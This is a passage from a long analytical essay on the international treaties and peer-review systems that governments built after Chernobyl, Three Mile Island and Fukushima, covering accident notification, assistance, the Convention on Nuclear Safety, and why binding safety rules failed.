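The experts could work this fast because the IAEA's staff gave them two draft treaties that drew on the guidelines. They could spend their time on a few disputed points instead of inventing a system for passing on warnings or requests for help. Governments had put off such agreements since the 1960s, and having drafts ready does not explain why they accepted them in 1986. The American expert said that his government had made a proposal in 1981, but that other countries had not been ready until the last few months. According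 to the IAEA's record of the special session, Hungary's delegate found it sad that the world had needed a major accident to reach even a preliminary consensus.

The accident made governments willing to sign the conventions, but officials had already settled much of their content. Those officials had been planning for emergencies, and nobody had draft rules ready for deciding which reactors were too dangerous to run.

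### When a state must give warning

The text of the first treaty is short. The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) fits it into seven pages. Article 1 sets out when the duty to notify applies, and lawyers call these conditions the trigger:

- The accident involves a facility or activity on the treaty's list.
- Radioactive material is escaping or is likely to escape.
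- The material has crossed an international border or may cross one.
- The release "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

The list includes any nuclear reactor "wherever located", plants that make or reprocess fuel, waste facilities, the transport of fuel and waste, radioactive sources for medicine and industry, and the radioactive power supplies of spacecraft. It does not exempt military reactors. The Swiss expert in Vienna welcomed the convention as the first multilateral treaty to cover military nuclear facilities.

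Once the trigger applies, Article 2 requires the state to tell the IAEA and any state that the release may affect "forthwith" what kind of accident has happened, and when and where it occurred. It must then promptly send any information it has that could help those states limit the harm. It can send everything through the IAEA, which passes the warning on to its own members, the treaty's members and any other country at risk. Every treaty member must keep a contact point open around the clock.

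Under Article 5, the information a state must send in the second step includes the known or suspected cause, the amount and composition of the release, how high it rose, the weather forecast, radiation measurements, and measures taken or planned to protect people outside the plant. The state has to send only what it has at the time, so it need not finish an investigation first, but it must add to the information as the emergency develops.

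The treaty sets no deadline in hours and gives nobody the power to inspect a plant to find out whether an accident has happened. According to the IAEA's record of the final expert meeting, Argentina complained that the experts had dropped an article requiring affected countries to report their own radiation measurements so that others could follow the cloud. It also complained that they had left out the 1985 guidelines' recommendations on which events to report and how neighbours should plan together, and had turned a clause on using the information in good faith into one that protects confidential information. The French expert said his government believed a state could still withhold information if releasing it might endanger national security. If other governments accepted this reading, a state could withhold a great deal about an accident at a military reactor.

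### The exception for nuclear weapons

The experts struggled to agree whether the treaty should also cover accidents with nuclear weapons and radioactive material from weapons tests. On 11 August Argentina, France, Greece, India, Iran, Japan and Spain proposed requiring states to report any nuclear accident that might matter to another country, whatever its source. Until the day before the final meeting, the American expert had orders to oppose any mention of weapons, even an implicit one. He cited national security and argued that weapons accidents and tests were not hazardous enough to need such detailed duties.

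India's expert answered the argument about the size of the hazard well. He said that if weapons were as safe as their owners maintained, the owners would have virtually nothing to report and so could lose nothing by accepting the duty. He was less convincing on national security, where he said other countries wanted only a prompt warning and no secrets. Even the time and place of an accident could reveal where a government kept its weapons or how it moved them.

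The compromise was Article 3, under which states "may notify" others of accidents that Article 1 does not cover. This adds almost nothing legally, because no rule had ever stopped a state from giving a warning. But it gave the nuclear powers an occasion to make promises. At the final meeting, the American, Soviet, British and Chinese experts said their governments would give such warnings voluntarily, or were prepared to do so. The French expert said France would have preferred a treaty covering every nuclear accident. The chairman asked the five governments to confirm their policies at the special session in September.

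All five did make official declarations, according to statements Egypt and India attached when they ratified the treaty. Overheid.nl's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, from the Dutch government's treaty database, reproduces both statements. India still thought the treaty had "serious and inherent defects" because it treated countries with nuclear weapons differently from others, but ratified it because of the five governments' "solemn assurances". India said it gave public declarations of policy the same weight as other international commitments. However, a nuclear power that broke its promise would not violate Article 3.

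The nuclear powers would not accept a duty to report accidents involving their weapons, even though this duty would not have required them to give up any weapons or tests.

### Help on request

The Assistance Convention covers more kinds of emergency than the notification treaty, as Egypt's expert noted, because it applies to any nuclear accident or "radiological emergency" and has no list of facilities. Berthold Moser, who wrote a commentary for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, thought it was unclear whether the convention covered emergencies involving nuclear weapons, since the IAEA deals with peaceful uses. He suggested an amendment to clarify this.

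A member that needs help may ask the IAEA, another international organisation or any other member, even if the accident began elsewhere. It must say what kind of help it needs, if it can. Under Article 2, a state that is asked must "promptly decide" whether it is in a position to help, and then say how much help it can give and on what terms. Each state makes that decision for itself, according to the IAEA's summary of the treaty, *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*. No state has a duty to help, and the country with the accident has no duty to ask for help or accept it.

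The draft the IAEA's staff gave the experts had been slightly stronger. It required a state that received a request to use its "best endeavours" to provide the help promptly, within the limits of its capability. When the meeting opened on 21 July, Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, addressed whether this left everything to the state's discretion. Pelzer quotes him as saying, "It is a bona fide obligation – but it does not go very far." In other words, a state would have had to consider the request in good faith and make a real effort. The experts removed even this obligation. Pelzer comments that states could reach the same result without any agreement.

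That is fair as a criticism of Article 2, but most of the treaty deals with the practical problems of sending people and equipment across a border in an emergency:

| Question | Answer in the Assistance Convention |
|---|---|
| Who is in charge? | The country that asked for help directs the work on its territory, unless the two sides agree otherwise. |
| Who pays? | The helper may offer its services free or ask for repayment. It should consider the needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear plants. |
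| Can the police arrest foreign helpers? | Helpers have immunity from arrest and prosecution for what they do as part of the work. |
| Who is liable if helpers cause damage? | The country that asked for help deals with the claims, except where individuals did the harm through wilful misconduct. |
| Can helpers cross a third country? | Members must try to make transit easier. |

The rules on immunity and liability settle in advance whether foreign doctors can be sued, so a government does not have to negotiate this while its reactor is burning. States can opt out of these rules, however, so they do not apply to every state in the same way.

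Some countries thought the rules favoured the helpers too much. Argentina's expert objected that a country suffering from an accident would also have to pay for damage its helpers caused. Luxembourg had no nuclear plants, but one of the world's largest was just across its border. It pointed out that a state could cause an accident, send help to the neighbour it had contaminated, and then bill the neighbour for it. The negotiators had left out the question of who was responsible for the accident. Luxembourg's expert said his government was very unlikely to sign.

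### Members, reservations and disputes

The notification treaty came into force on 27 October 1986. It needed only three states to commit themselves, and Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway did so by signing on the day it opened for signature. The Soviet Union ratified it in December, before the United States (1988), France (1989) and Britain (1990). The Assistance Convention came into force on 26 February 1987.

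The notification convention now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. They are four international organisations and 132 states, 31 of which have working nuclear power plants. Overheid.nl's record of changes shows that Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan joined in 2025. North Korea signed in 1986 and said that it would apply both conventions provisionally, but it has not ratified the notification convention. In November 2005, Pelzer counted 97 parties to the notification convention and 94 to the assistance convention.

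The most important reservations concern disputes. Under Article 11 of the Notification Convention, states that disagree about its meaning or application must first consult each other. If they can't settle the dispute within a year, either state can take it to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice. But a state can declare that it does not accept this procedure, and other members then can't use it against that state. The Soviet Union made such a declaration, as did China, France, India, Israel and Pakistan, among many others. The Assistance Convention has the same procedure and allows the same declaration. If another Soviet reactor had exploded in 1987 and the Soviet government had said nothing, Sweden could have protested and negotiated, but could not have used Article 11 to take the Soviet Union to court.

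When Italy ratified the notification convention in 1990, it declared Article 1 unsatisfactory and said that states should report every accident, including those that affected only their own territory. Saudi Arabia had taken the same position a few months earlier.

### Would the treaty have made Moscow speak?

If the Early Notification Convention had been in force in April 1986 and the Soviet Union had been a party to it, Chernobyl would have met two of its conditions, since reactors are on the convention's list of facilities and the core was certainly releasing radioactive material. It would have been harder to establish when Soviet officials knew enough to see that the material might cross a border, and whether they had to regard it as significant for another country.

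On Saturday 26 April, Soviet leaders believed the reactor was intact and could honestly have concluded that the treaty did not apply. But the duty falls on the state, which includes its local officials, and those in Pripyat apparently knew about the radiation almost at once. The plant was also close to Belarus. Ukraine and Belarus were Soviet republics, but each joined the notification treaty as a separate party, so on a very literal reading a cloud drifting north would soon have crossed from one party's territory into another's. No one in Moscow would have seen it that way. It is therefore doubtful that the treaty would have required a warning on Saturday, and the main obstacle to one that day was bad information inside the Soviet system.

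By Sunday it would have been much harder to deny that the treaty applied. The authorities were evacuating a whole town, so they could hardly have thought the release was too small to matter to people nearby, though they might still have hoped it would stay within the Soviet Union.

On Monday the Politburo heard that the cloud had already reached Vilnius, in Soviet Lithuania, which bordered Poland, and that the Americans would notice it. This left little doubt that the treaty would have applied, because it requires only that a release "could be" significant. Detection abroad would not by itself have shown that the release was significant, since instruments can detect traces far too small to hurt anyone, but the reactor was still releasing material that nobody had managed to measure properly.

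The TASS notice that evening would not have met the duty, because it did not mention the radiation and was addressed to the public rather than to the IAEA and the countries at risk. Article 5 would also have required the government to send the measurements it already had.

Pelzer, by contrast, reads Article 1 as letting the state that had the accident decide whether material has escaped and whether it matters to anyone else. After Chernobyl, the Soviet Union asserted that the release had no harmful effects on other countries. He argues that if the treaty had been in force, the Soviet Union would probably have kept silent and would have been within its rights. In his view, the treaty creates "obligations for the willing only", meaning governments that would probably have given a warning anyway.

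The negotiating record gives Pelzer some support. Italy's expert understood Article 1 in the same way and refused to join the consensus on it. With Austria and Switzerland, he had proposed that a state must notify others whenever an accident led it to take emergency measures to protect its own population. This rule would have been much harder to evade, and the evacuation of Pripyat on Sunday would have required the Soviet Union to notify other states. Some experts objected that the proposal went beyond the Board's instructions, which covered accidents with possible effects across borders, and it failed. Pelzer can reasonably say that governments rejected an objective test.

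But Article 1 does not mention the opinion of the state that had the accident. Its test is whether the material "may" cross a border and "could" be significant, and these are questions of fact. Other articles explicitly leave choices to governments. Article 3 says that states "may notify", and Article 9 lets them make further agreements "where deemed appropriate". Article 11 also counts against Pelzer, because if a state's own view of the trigger were final, a court would have nothing to decide in a dispute about it.

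Several governments put this more objective reading on record in Vienna, according to the IAEA. The Dutch expert admitted that the judgement lay "in the first instance" with the state where the accident happened, but thought the convention implicitly covered any accident serious enough to need extensive protective measures outside the plant. Australia's expert said that in doubtful cases states should presume they had to notify. He based this partly on a principle from the UN's 1972 environmental conference in Stockholm, that states must make sure activities under their control do not damage the environment of other states.

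The objective reading seems legally better, and under it silence on Monday would have been a breach. Pelzer better describes what would have happened next. The Soviet Union would have made the first judgement about the trigger, and its declaration on disputes would have prevented any court from reviewing that judgement under the treaty. Its diplomats could also have argued over the word "significance". Switzerland's expert noted that European governments had interpreted the international radiation limits very differently after Chernobyl, and Canada and Portugal joined him in asking for a clearer definition.

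Despite his criticism, Pelzer defends both conventions as what governments could achieve at the time. He argues that negotiations tend to produce vaguer results when more states take part, and these talks took place during the Cold War on a subject that governments found highly sensitive. The existing law was also worse, because in April 1986 other countries could appeal only to a vague principle of good neighbourliness or to a 1979 treaty on air pollution that may not have covered radioactivity. Both conventions also encourage countries to make more precise agreements with their neighbours, and a great many did.

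It is hard to know whether governments could have achieved more. The American position on weapons looked fixed until it changed the day before the talks ended, so other positions might have moved with more time, but more time would also have let the fear fade. The European Community, a smaller group of neighbours with a long habit of making common rules, did go further. In December 1987 it required its members to notify one another when they decided to take widespread measures to protect the public in a radiological emergency, which is close to the trigger that Austria, Italy and Switzerland had wanted. Cameron (1988), in *Nuclear Safety After Chernobyl*, explains the wider agreements less forgivingly than Pelzer does. He calls the conventions a considerable achievement, but thinks they also show how determined governments were to keep national control of nuclear matters.

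## Why did states accept safety reviews but refuse binding safety rules?

The two conventions of 1986 apply after an accident. Making another one less likely required outsiders to examine how each country built and ran its reactors. Governments were much more willing to let foreigners examine their plants than to take orders from them. By 2005 every country with a working nuclear power station belonged to a treaty that obliged it to report on the safety of its plants and face questions from the other members. But no worldwide treaty sets a technical standard that a reactor must meet to keep running.

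### Reviews after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water and part of the core melted. The containment held and very little radioactive material escaped, but the accident frightened the industry. On the advice of a panel set up by President Carter, American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) (Claims Journal, 2010). The IAEA began offering reviews by Operational Safety Review Teams (OSART) in 1982. In 1983 it set up an Incident Reporting System, through which countries share reports of malfunctions so that others can check for the same weakness.

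INPO sends its own staff and specialists from other companies to evaluate American plants. It keeps its reports confidential and can't fine anyone or revoke a licence, but companies find it hard to ignore. According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington research centre, INPO takes unresolved problems to the company's board, and executives may lose their jobs. A plant's rating affects the price of its insurance and how much cover it can get. In some cases the pressure leads to a plant shutdown. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, but it emerged with more authority.

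INPO criticises power companies even though they run it. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the NRC, the American regulator, describes an INPO board made up of twelve chief executives and two presidents of power companies. These companies have reason to be strict with one another, since an accident at one company's plant can turn the public against all of them. The NRC can also close a plant by law, so a company that ignores INPO may have to deal with the more powerful regulator. In 2010, the co-chairman of a White House commission that was considering INPO as a model for the oil industry said that any such body would have to be in addition to strong federal regulation.

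### What Chernobyl added

OSART missions began in 1983 at a South Korean plant, but none went to the Soviet Union until after Chernobyl. The country list in the IAEA's *Operational Safety Review Team (OSART)* shows none in Ukraine before 1988 or in Russia before 1989. Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria all received their first missions between 1988 and 1990. Accepting outside reviewers was a real change for governments that had treated reactor faults as state secrets.

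Nuclear operators also founded an international counterpart to INPO, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in Moscow in 1989. Its purpose is to share good practices and lessons, according to INPO's Jeff Place in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). In 1990 the IAEA and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES), which rates events from 1 to 7 so that the public can compare them. Three Mile Island is rated 5 and Chernobyl 7. The country where the event happened chooses the rating.

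The IAEA's safety advisers introduced the term "safety culture" in INSAG-1, the report that put too much blame on Chernobyl's operators. The term means that an organisation and its people put safety first even when nobody is checking. In the 1992 revision, the advisers applied it to the Soviet designers and regulators as well. The idea was useful, and governments could easily accept it because they could promise to improve the safety culture at their plants without admitting that any particular reactor was too dangerous to run.

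### How a review works

A government that wants an OSART mission writes to the IAEA 18 to 24 months ahead and names the plant. About a year before the visit, two IAEA staff meet the plant's managers to agree on which subjects the team will cover. The plant assesses itself and sends the team a package of documents. The plant, its owner or the national regulator normally pays for the mission.

The team has two leaders from the agency and up to 16 outside experts. A guide from the IAEA (2023) requires them to have at least ten years' experience in the nuclear field and excludes anyone from the host country. They stay for three weeks, generally spending more than half of that time watching people at work, and also read procedures and interview staff. They compare notes each day, and at the end they give the manager recommendations, milder suggestions, and a list of good practices that other plants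 could copy. They measure the plant against the IAEA's voluntary safety standards and do not give it an overall mark.

At first only the IAEA, the operator and the regulator see the report. According to the IAEA's *What happens after an OSART mission?*, the restriction ends after 90 days unless the host country asks to keep it. About 18 months after the mission, a few team members return and grade the plant's work on each problem as resolved, satisfactory so far or insufficient so far. A plant with insufficient progress faces no penalty from the agency, and the host country can ask to keep the follow-up report restricted too.

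The standard review subjects include training, maintenance and emergency plans, but not the basic design of the reactor. A team visiting Chernobyl in 1985 might have noticed how freely the staff changed procedures, but it would probably have missed the fault in the control rods. The IAEA later sent separate missions to Bulgaria, Russia, Slovakia and Ukraine that covered design as well as operation.

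WANO's reviews are arranged between companies, so no government has to ask for one. Operators accept regular reviews, now about every four years, as a condition of membership. The reviewers come mostly from other members' plants, and their report goes to the operator rather than to the public. If the managers ignore the report, WANO can take the matter to the company's chief executive, but it can't close the plant.

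Operators speak more openly when they know their admissions will stay private, but secrecy also keeps useful lessons from people outside the review. WANO's *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) acknowledges that nobody has systematically collected the lessons new plants learned from their pre-startup reviews, so companies building their first reactor can't easily find them.

### Negotiating the Convention on Nuclear Safety

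The treaty on preventing accidents took much longer than the two conventions of 1986, which did not govern how countries ran their reactors. In 1990 the members of the European Community proposed a conference on reactor safety. At that conference, in 1991, Germany's environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, called for a convention. About 100 experts from 45 countries then needed seven meetings over two years to agree on a draft.

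In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's collection on nuclear law, Odette Jankowitsch-Prevor, who was secretary to the experts, describes the main split between countries. Those with few or no nuclear plants, mostly European, wanted a general treaty that also covered waste and other nuclear facilities, and to which members could add annexes with detailed standards. Some of these countries also wanted the IAEA to carry out compulsory checks. Countries with large nuclear programmes largely got what they wanted, which was a single short treaty of broad principles, limited to power stations and without annexes.

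During the talks, the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, interviewed representatives of 24 countries. According to its report *Nuclear Safety* (1993), 21 of them opposed binding technical standards and enforcement by an international body. The other three wanted both. They had no working nuclear power plants, but their neighbours did, so an accident could contaminate their land while other countries would bear the cost of stricter rules.

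American officials argued that a common standard would settle at the "lowest common denominator", below what many countries already required. Officials from two of the three dissenting countries replied that Western plants already exceeded the proposed standards, and that the purpose was to bring the worst reactors up to a minimum. Their answer is mostly convincing, because an international minimum does not stop countries from setting stricter rules. But the minimum could still do some harm if companies used it to argue against stricter rules at home.

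The Americans had a better argument, which was that strict standards would limit who signed. They particularly wanted the former Soviet republics and eastern European countries to join, since many reactors there lacked emergency cooling or a containment. These countries could not have met strict standards quickly and would probably have stayed out. But two senior officials in the IAEA's safety division worried that the draft required too little. One told the auditors that opponents of nuclear power could easily call it weak. His deputy thought it would be technically flawed unless it dealt with the problem reactors.

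### What the convention requires

Diplomats adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, and it came into force in October 1996. It covers only civil nuclear power stations on land, so it is narrower in scope than the notification treaty.

Each member must have nuclear safety laws, a licensing system, and a regulator with enough money and authority to inspect plants and enforce the rules. The regulator's work must be effectively separate from the work of any organisation that promotes nuclear power. This separation matters because the Soviet Union had no independent regulator in 1986. Members must also ensure plants have enough trained staff, assess their safety throughout their lives, and prepare for emergencies. A country planning a new plant must consult neighbours the plant is likely to affect. But each state largely decides for itself what counts as enough money or a safe design.

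Article 6 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety comes closest to restraining its members. They must review their existing plants as soon as possible and urgently make all "reasonably practicable" improvements. If they can't bring a plant up to the required level, they should plan to shut it down as soon as practically possible. But in deciding when, they may consider their energy needs, the alternatives, and the social, environmental and economic effects. Jankowitsch-Prevor writes that the article was clearly aimed at reactors in central Europe and the former Soviet Union, although it applies to all members. A government that depended on such a reactor for electricity could use these exceptions to keep it running for years, and nobody else could set a shutdown date.

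The negotiators called the treaty an "incentive convention", a term that had no earlier meaning in international law. It contains no sanctions and gives no role to a court. Members that disagree about what it requires consult one another at a meeting. The drafters expected governments to improve their plants out of enlightened self-interest and to avoid looking bad in front of other regulators.

At least every three years, each member submits a national report on how it is carrying out its duties. The other members read it, send written questions, and then discuss it with the country's representatives in a closed meeting in Vienna. Preparing the report also requires the country's officials to review its whole safety system.

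Three IAEA lawyers, writing in the same collection, think these meetings worked better than sceptics had expected. The second meeting, in 2002, drew about three times as many delegates as the first, in 1999, and many governments began publishing their reports. In 2005 the members concluded that every country present was meeting the convention's requirements, a conclusion that looked much too generous after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

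### Fukushima and compulsory reviews

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power and cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Three reactors melted down, and more than 160,000 people fled. Hibbs (2015) points out in *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* that the convention already covered the weaknesses behind the accident. Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, although the convention required the two roles to be separate. Hibbs thinks Japan had also fallen short of the convention's article on choosing safe sites. Yet Japan had reported in 2010 that it was implementing the convention.

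By then the members had held four review meetings. They could question Japan about its regulator and its coastal plants, but could not make it change either one. Binding rules might not have prevented the accident, because somebody would still have had to recognise that the sea wall was too low. The regulator's lack of independence was much easier to see, and there was already a rule against it, but nobody could enforce that rule.

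Soon after the accident, Russia and Switzerland proposed making the IAEA's reviews and safety standards compulsory. The agency's staff were more cautious but considered reviewing a tenth of the world's reactors within three years, possibly choosing them at random. Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (2011) describes how their plan was weakened in later drafts. In one draft, countries would "commit to periodically invite peer reviews", but by 29 August they were "strongly encouraged to voluntarily host" them.

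Diplomats told Reuters that the United States, India, Pakistan and China were among the countries insisting on national responsibility. One Western diplomat blamed fading memories of Fukushima, less than six months after the accident.

The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the weaker plan on 13 September. All 35 members voted for it, including Germany, whose envoy called the text "a matter of regret" (Kimball 2011, *'Too weak'*). Canada told the Board that people would see the plan as "a timid response" (Industrial Info Resources). France, Switzerland, Denmark and Singapore were also disappointed (Eco-Business, *IAEA states back post-Fukushima nuclear safety plan*). A few days later the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, called for mandatory inspections.

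Some of these governments had changed their minds. In 1993, when American auditors interviewed representatives of France, Germany and Canada, only countries without working plants wanted binding standards and enforcement. By 2011, countries no longer divided simply by whether they had reactors. France had more to lose from strict rules than almost any other country, but its own regulator already made operators upgrade old plants, so it may have expected to meet an international standard fairly easily.

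The commitment that governments rejected in 2011 would have required them only to invite regular safety reviews. A country could have ignored every recommendation and kept its reactors running. Governments may have feared that regular reviews would become inspections in practice, especially if the results were public.

### The Swiss amendment

In December 2013 Switzerland proposed adding a paragraph to Article 18 of the convention, which covers design and construction. New plants would have to be designed and built with the aim of preventing accidents and, if one happened, "avoiding releases of radionuclides causing long-term off-site contamination". The trouble came from the last sentence, which said that "these objectives shall also be applied to existing plants" to find suitable improvements.

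This was still an objective rather than a detailed engineering rule, so the members would have had to work out what it meant for each kind of reactor. But more than half of the world's reactors were at least 30 years old, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*. Adding modern safety systems to them could be extremely expensive or, in some cases, impossible.

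European regulators had made operators upgrade their plants continually. American regulators relied more on smaller and cheaper measures, which they and the industry considered effective. Bloomberg cites industry estimates that French companies were spending about four times as much on safety upgrades as American ones. American experts acknowledged that many older plants might have to close if the convention required major reconstruction. European Union members would have had to change little, because the EU had adopted its own directive on upgrading old reactors in July 2014.

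Hibbs reports that reactor manufacturers also lobbied their governments to make sure the new wording would not favour a competitor's design. The American AP1000 is designed to hold melted fuel inside the reactor vessel, while the French EPR and the Russian VVER-1000 use a "core catcher" outside it.

At a review meeting in April 2014, two-thirds of the members present and voting agreed to send Switzerland's proposed amendment to a special conference. ENSI (2014), the Swiss nuclear regulator, considered this a significant success. The conference could have adopted the amendment by another two-thirds majority, and three-quarters of the members would then have had to ratify it. But according to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), the countries that prepared the conference thought it should decide by consensus. The conference agreed, so every opponent had a veto.

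Diplomats said the United States and Russia both opposed the amendment (Nasralla, 2015, *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*). Russia had supported compulsory reviews four years earlier. Some opponents argued that national parliaments would take years to ratify a change, when the aim was to improve safety quickly. This concern was fair, since a 2005 amendment to a treaty on the protection of nuclear material was still not in force ten years later. But members could have improved their plants while they waited, so the delay does not justify rejecting the rule altogether.

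It is also odd that the United States fought so hard against an amendment it could have declined to ratify. World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change* explains that the amendment would have bound only the states that ratified it. But staying outside would have embarrassed the country with the most reactors, and opponents of its older plants could have cited the new standard against them. Rafael Grossi, the Argentine ambassador who chaired the conference, also warned against a "two tiered, two speed" system.

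On 9 February 2015 the conference adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. It contains much of the Swiss idea but is not legally binding, and its principles guide members only "as appropriate". Under the declaration, new plants should avoid releases large enough to require long-term protective measures. For existing plants, governments should carry out regular safety assessments and make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements in good time. The convention already required practicable improvements, so owners of old reactors had little to fear.

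Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss regulator, called the result a success for nuclear safety and for Switzerland in ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*. Bloomberg, however, quotes him as saying that the goal of improving nuclear safety worldwide had not been achieved. Both views have some basis. The declaration made members report on how they were applying the principles, and the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) still covers them. But France's regulator pointed out that the declaration did not strengthen anyone's legal obligations.

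In 1994, governments had accepted a clause on shutting unsafe plants, and everyone understood that it was about Soviet-designed reactors. The countries that owned those reactors needed Western help and were in a poor position to refuse. The Swiss amendment would have applied to old American plants, and the United States could block it. Hibbs similarly argues that Chernobyl was so bad that the Soviet Union lost its political leverage, whereas governments found it easier to resist major changes after Three Mile Island and Fukushima.

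### The review meetings up to 2026

The convention grew from 77 members in 2015 to 98 in April 2026, when 87 of them attended the tenth review meeting. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026), members had sent one another 5,481 written questions and answered all but 79. The reviewers listed 207 areas of good performance and 164 challenges, and made 57 suggestions. They praised Switzerland, for example, in four areas and told it to watch its long-term supply of technical expertise (ENSI, 2026).

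Thirteen members sent no report, but this matters little for reactor safety because none of them has a nuclear power station. It matters more that China, which is building more reactors than any other country, reported late, and that Bangladesh, which is building its first plant, did not answer the written questions it received. Iran, which has a plant at Bushehr, still does not belong to the convention. The groups that examined the reports also applied different standards, so their praise is not directly comparable.

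The war in Ukraine has exposed a more basic limit. Russian forces have occupied Zaporizhzhia, Europe's largest nuclear plant, since March 2022. One member told the meeting that it could only partly fulfil its safety duties because it had lost control of a plant in an armed conflict. The IAEA's summary did not name the country, but the UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) said Russia's presence was preventing Ukraine's regulator from doing its job. The members could record this dispute but had no means of settling it. At the same meeting, Russia was one of three countries that gave presentations in a session on strengthening national regulators.

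The next review meeting is due in April 2029.

### Do the reviews make plants safer?

Plant operators evidently take the advice from OSART missions seriously, even though nobody can force them to. The best available figure comes from the IAEA's examination of 35 follow-up visits between 2012 and 2018, which found that operators had resolved more than 95% of the problems the missions had identified or were making satisfactory progress on them, as reported in World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews*.

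But this doesn't show how much the reviews reduce the risk of an accident. Some of the problems may have been minor, and "satisfactory progress" includes unfinished work. The agency was assessing its own programme, and the plants all had owners or governments willing to invite a team. An operator might follow every recommendation on training and still have a sea wall that is too low.

Severe accidents are also too rare for a simple before-and-after comparison. If there are fewer now than in the 1980s, better reactors, national regulators and the closure of old plants could all have contributed. Place calls the industry's improvement over the past 40 years "pretty remarkable", but gives most of the credit to the companies that run the plants. Hibbs thinks the convention may well have raised safety standards, but says its success "can't really be quantified".

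### Would binding rules have worked better?

Defenders of voluntary rules argue that a legal minimum is difficult to raise once countries agree on it. The failure of the Swiss amendment supports them, although some of the governments that make this argument helped defeat the amendment. The negotiators could have made the treaty more flexible by including detailed annexes, which the smaller nuclear countries wanted in the early 1990s. Members could then have updated technical rules without rewriting the main text, as international aviation has done for decades.

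Governments also worry that an international regulator would blur responsibility for safety. If the IAEA approved a reactor that later exploded, the operator and the national regulator could each blame the agency. But operators already remain responsible for running reactors safely after a national regulator approves them. An international minimum standard could leave both the operator's and the regulator's responsibilities in place.

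The argument about frankness is stronger. People are less likely to admit mistakes to someone who can shut down their plant. But this is a reason to keep confidential reviews, not to refuse binding rules. American operators have had both for more than forty years, with INPO reviewing them in private and the government regulator enforcing the law.

By May 2022 Ukraine had hosted 14 OSART missions and Bulgaria seven, so the reviewers reached many of the Soviet-designed plants that had worried Western governments. France had hosted 34, but the United States had hosted only nine, and India just one, in 2012. This record partly supports critics who say the voluntary system spares the worst performers, since they can avoid a review or ignore its findings. Hibbs notes that countries selling reactors now urge first-time buyers to invite a review, and that people may suspect a government of hiding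 something if it refuses. This pressure works best on countries that need foreign help or public approval, and has much less effect on a large country with an established industry.

A review's advice is not enough when a plant needs repairs that its owner can't afford, or has a design that no repair can make safe. The critics are right that the convention leaves the decision with the government that has the most to lose from closing the plant. Its defenders can answer that this government might never have joined a stricter treaty. That risk was serious in 1994, when the owners of the most dangerous reactors were poor and short of electricity. It was a weaker excuse in 2015, when the main objection came from the United States, which could afford to upgrade or replace its plants.

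## Who shut reactors, and who paid for the damage?

Some governments closed reactors after Chernobyl, but no treaty required them to. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and Ukraine and Slovakia closed plants under agreements with richer countries. These permanent closures are the strongest evidence that the response to the accident included restraint as well as procedural duties. But several came many years later, and most RBMKs stayed open long after 1986.

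### The RBMKs that kept running

In July 1986 Boris Shcherbina, who led the government's investigation, told the Politburo that the Soviet Union should stop building RBMKs, according to the National Security Archive. It was harder to decide whether to close the existing ones. They made up about 40% of Soviet nuclear plants and accounted for 37% of emergency shutdowns during the previous five-year plan, so they didn't break down unusually often. They were dangerous under rare conditions, and engineers could reduce that danger without closing them.

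Engineers installed extra neutron absorbers in the core to weaken the void effect, so that losing water to boiling had less effect on the reaction. The absorbers also weakened the reaction in normal running, so the plants needed slightly more enriched uranium. The engineers also redesigned the control rods and made the emergency shutdown faster. They could not add a full containment to an old RBMK.

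The CIA expected the accident to make little difference to the Soviet reactor-building programme. In a secret assessment, since published by the National Security Archive, its analysts estimated that the Soviet Union would lose four or five of the 35 reactors planned for 1986 to 1990. About 80% of the reactors being planned or built were of a newer type, so the government could give up the RBMK fairly cheaply. The analysts also thought that Soviet leaders were determined to depend less on oil and gas, and that public opposition would have little effect. The protest at Ignalina later showed that they had underestimated the public.

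In 1986, the Chernobyl plant had two more RBMK reactors under construction and plans for another six, which would have made it the largest nuclear plant in the world, according to World Nuclear News' *Funding pledge and tributes paid at Chernobyl anniversary* (2026). None of the eight ever ran. But the three undamaged reactors went back into service beside the wreck, and the last one closed only in 2000, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Essentials*. The Soviet Union wanted their electricity, and so did Ukraine after independence in 1991.

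By April 2026, seven RBMKs were left, all in Russia. Hinderstein writes that they date from 1990 or earlier and have had safety upgrades based on lessons from the accident.

### What Ukraine got for closing Chernobyl

Western governments could not order Ukraine to close the plant, so they negotiated. In 1995 Ukraine signed a memorandum with the G7 countries and the European Commission, agreeing to shut reactors 1 to 3. This led to the Chernobyl Shelter Fund, which opened in 1997. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), an international bank founded to help formerly communist countries, managed the fund. The bank's *Making Chornobyl safe* describes the work (Chornobyl is the Ukrainian spelling).

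Ukraine badly needed help with Unit 4. The sarcophagus, a concrete shelter that Soviet workers had hurriedly built over the wreck in 1986, was unstable. With money from the fund, two French companies built the New Safe Confinement, a steel arch 110 metres high and 257 metres wide. They assembled it away from the reactor to reduce workers' exposure to radiation, then slid it into place in 2016. Ukraine took charge of it in 2019. The arch should keep radioactive material in for at least 100 years while cranes inside it take the sarcophagus apart.

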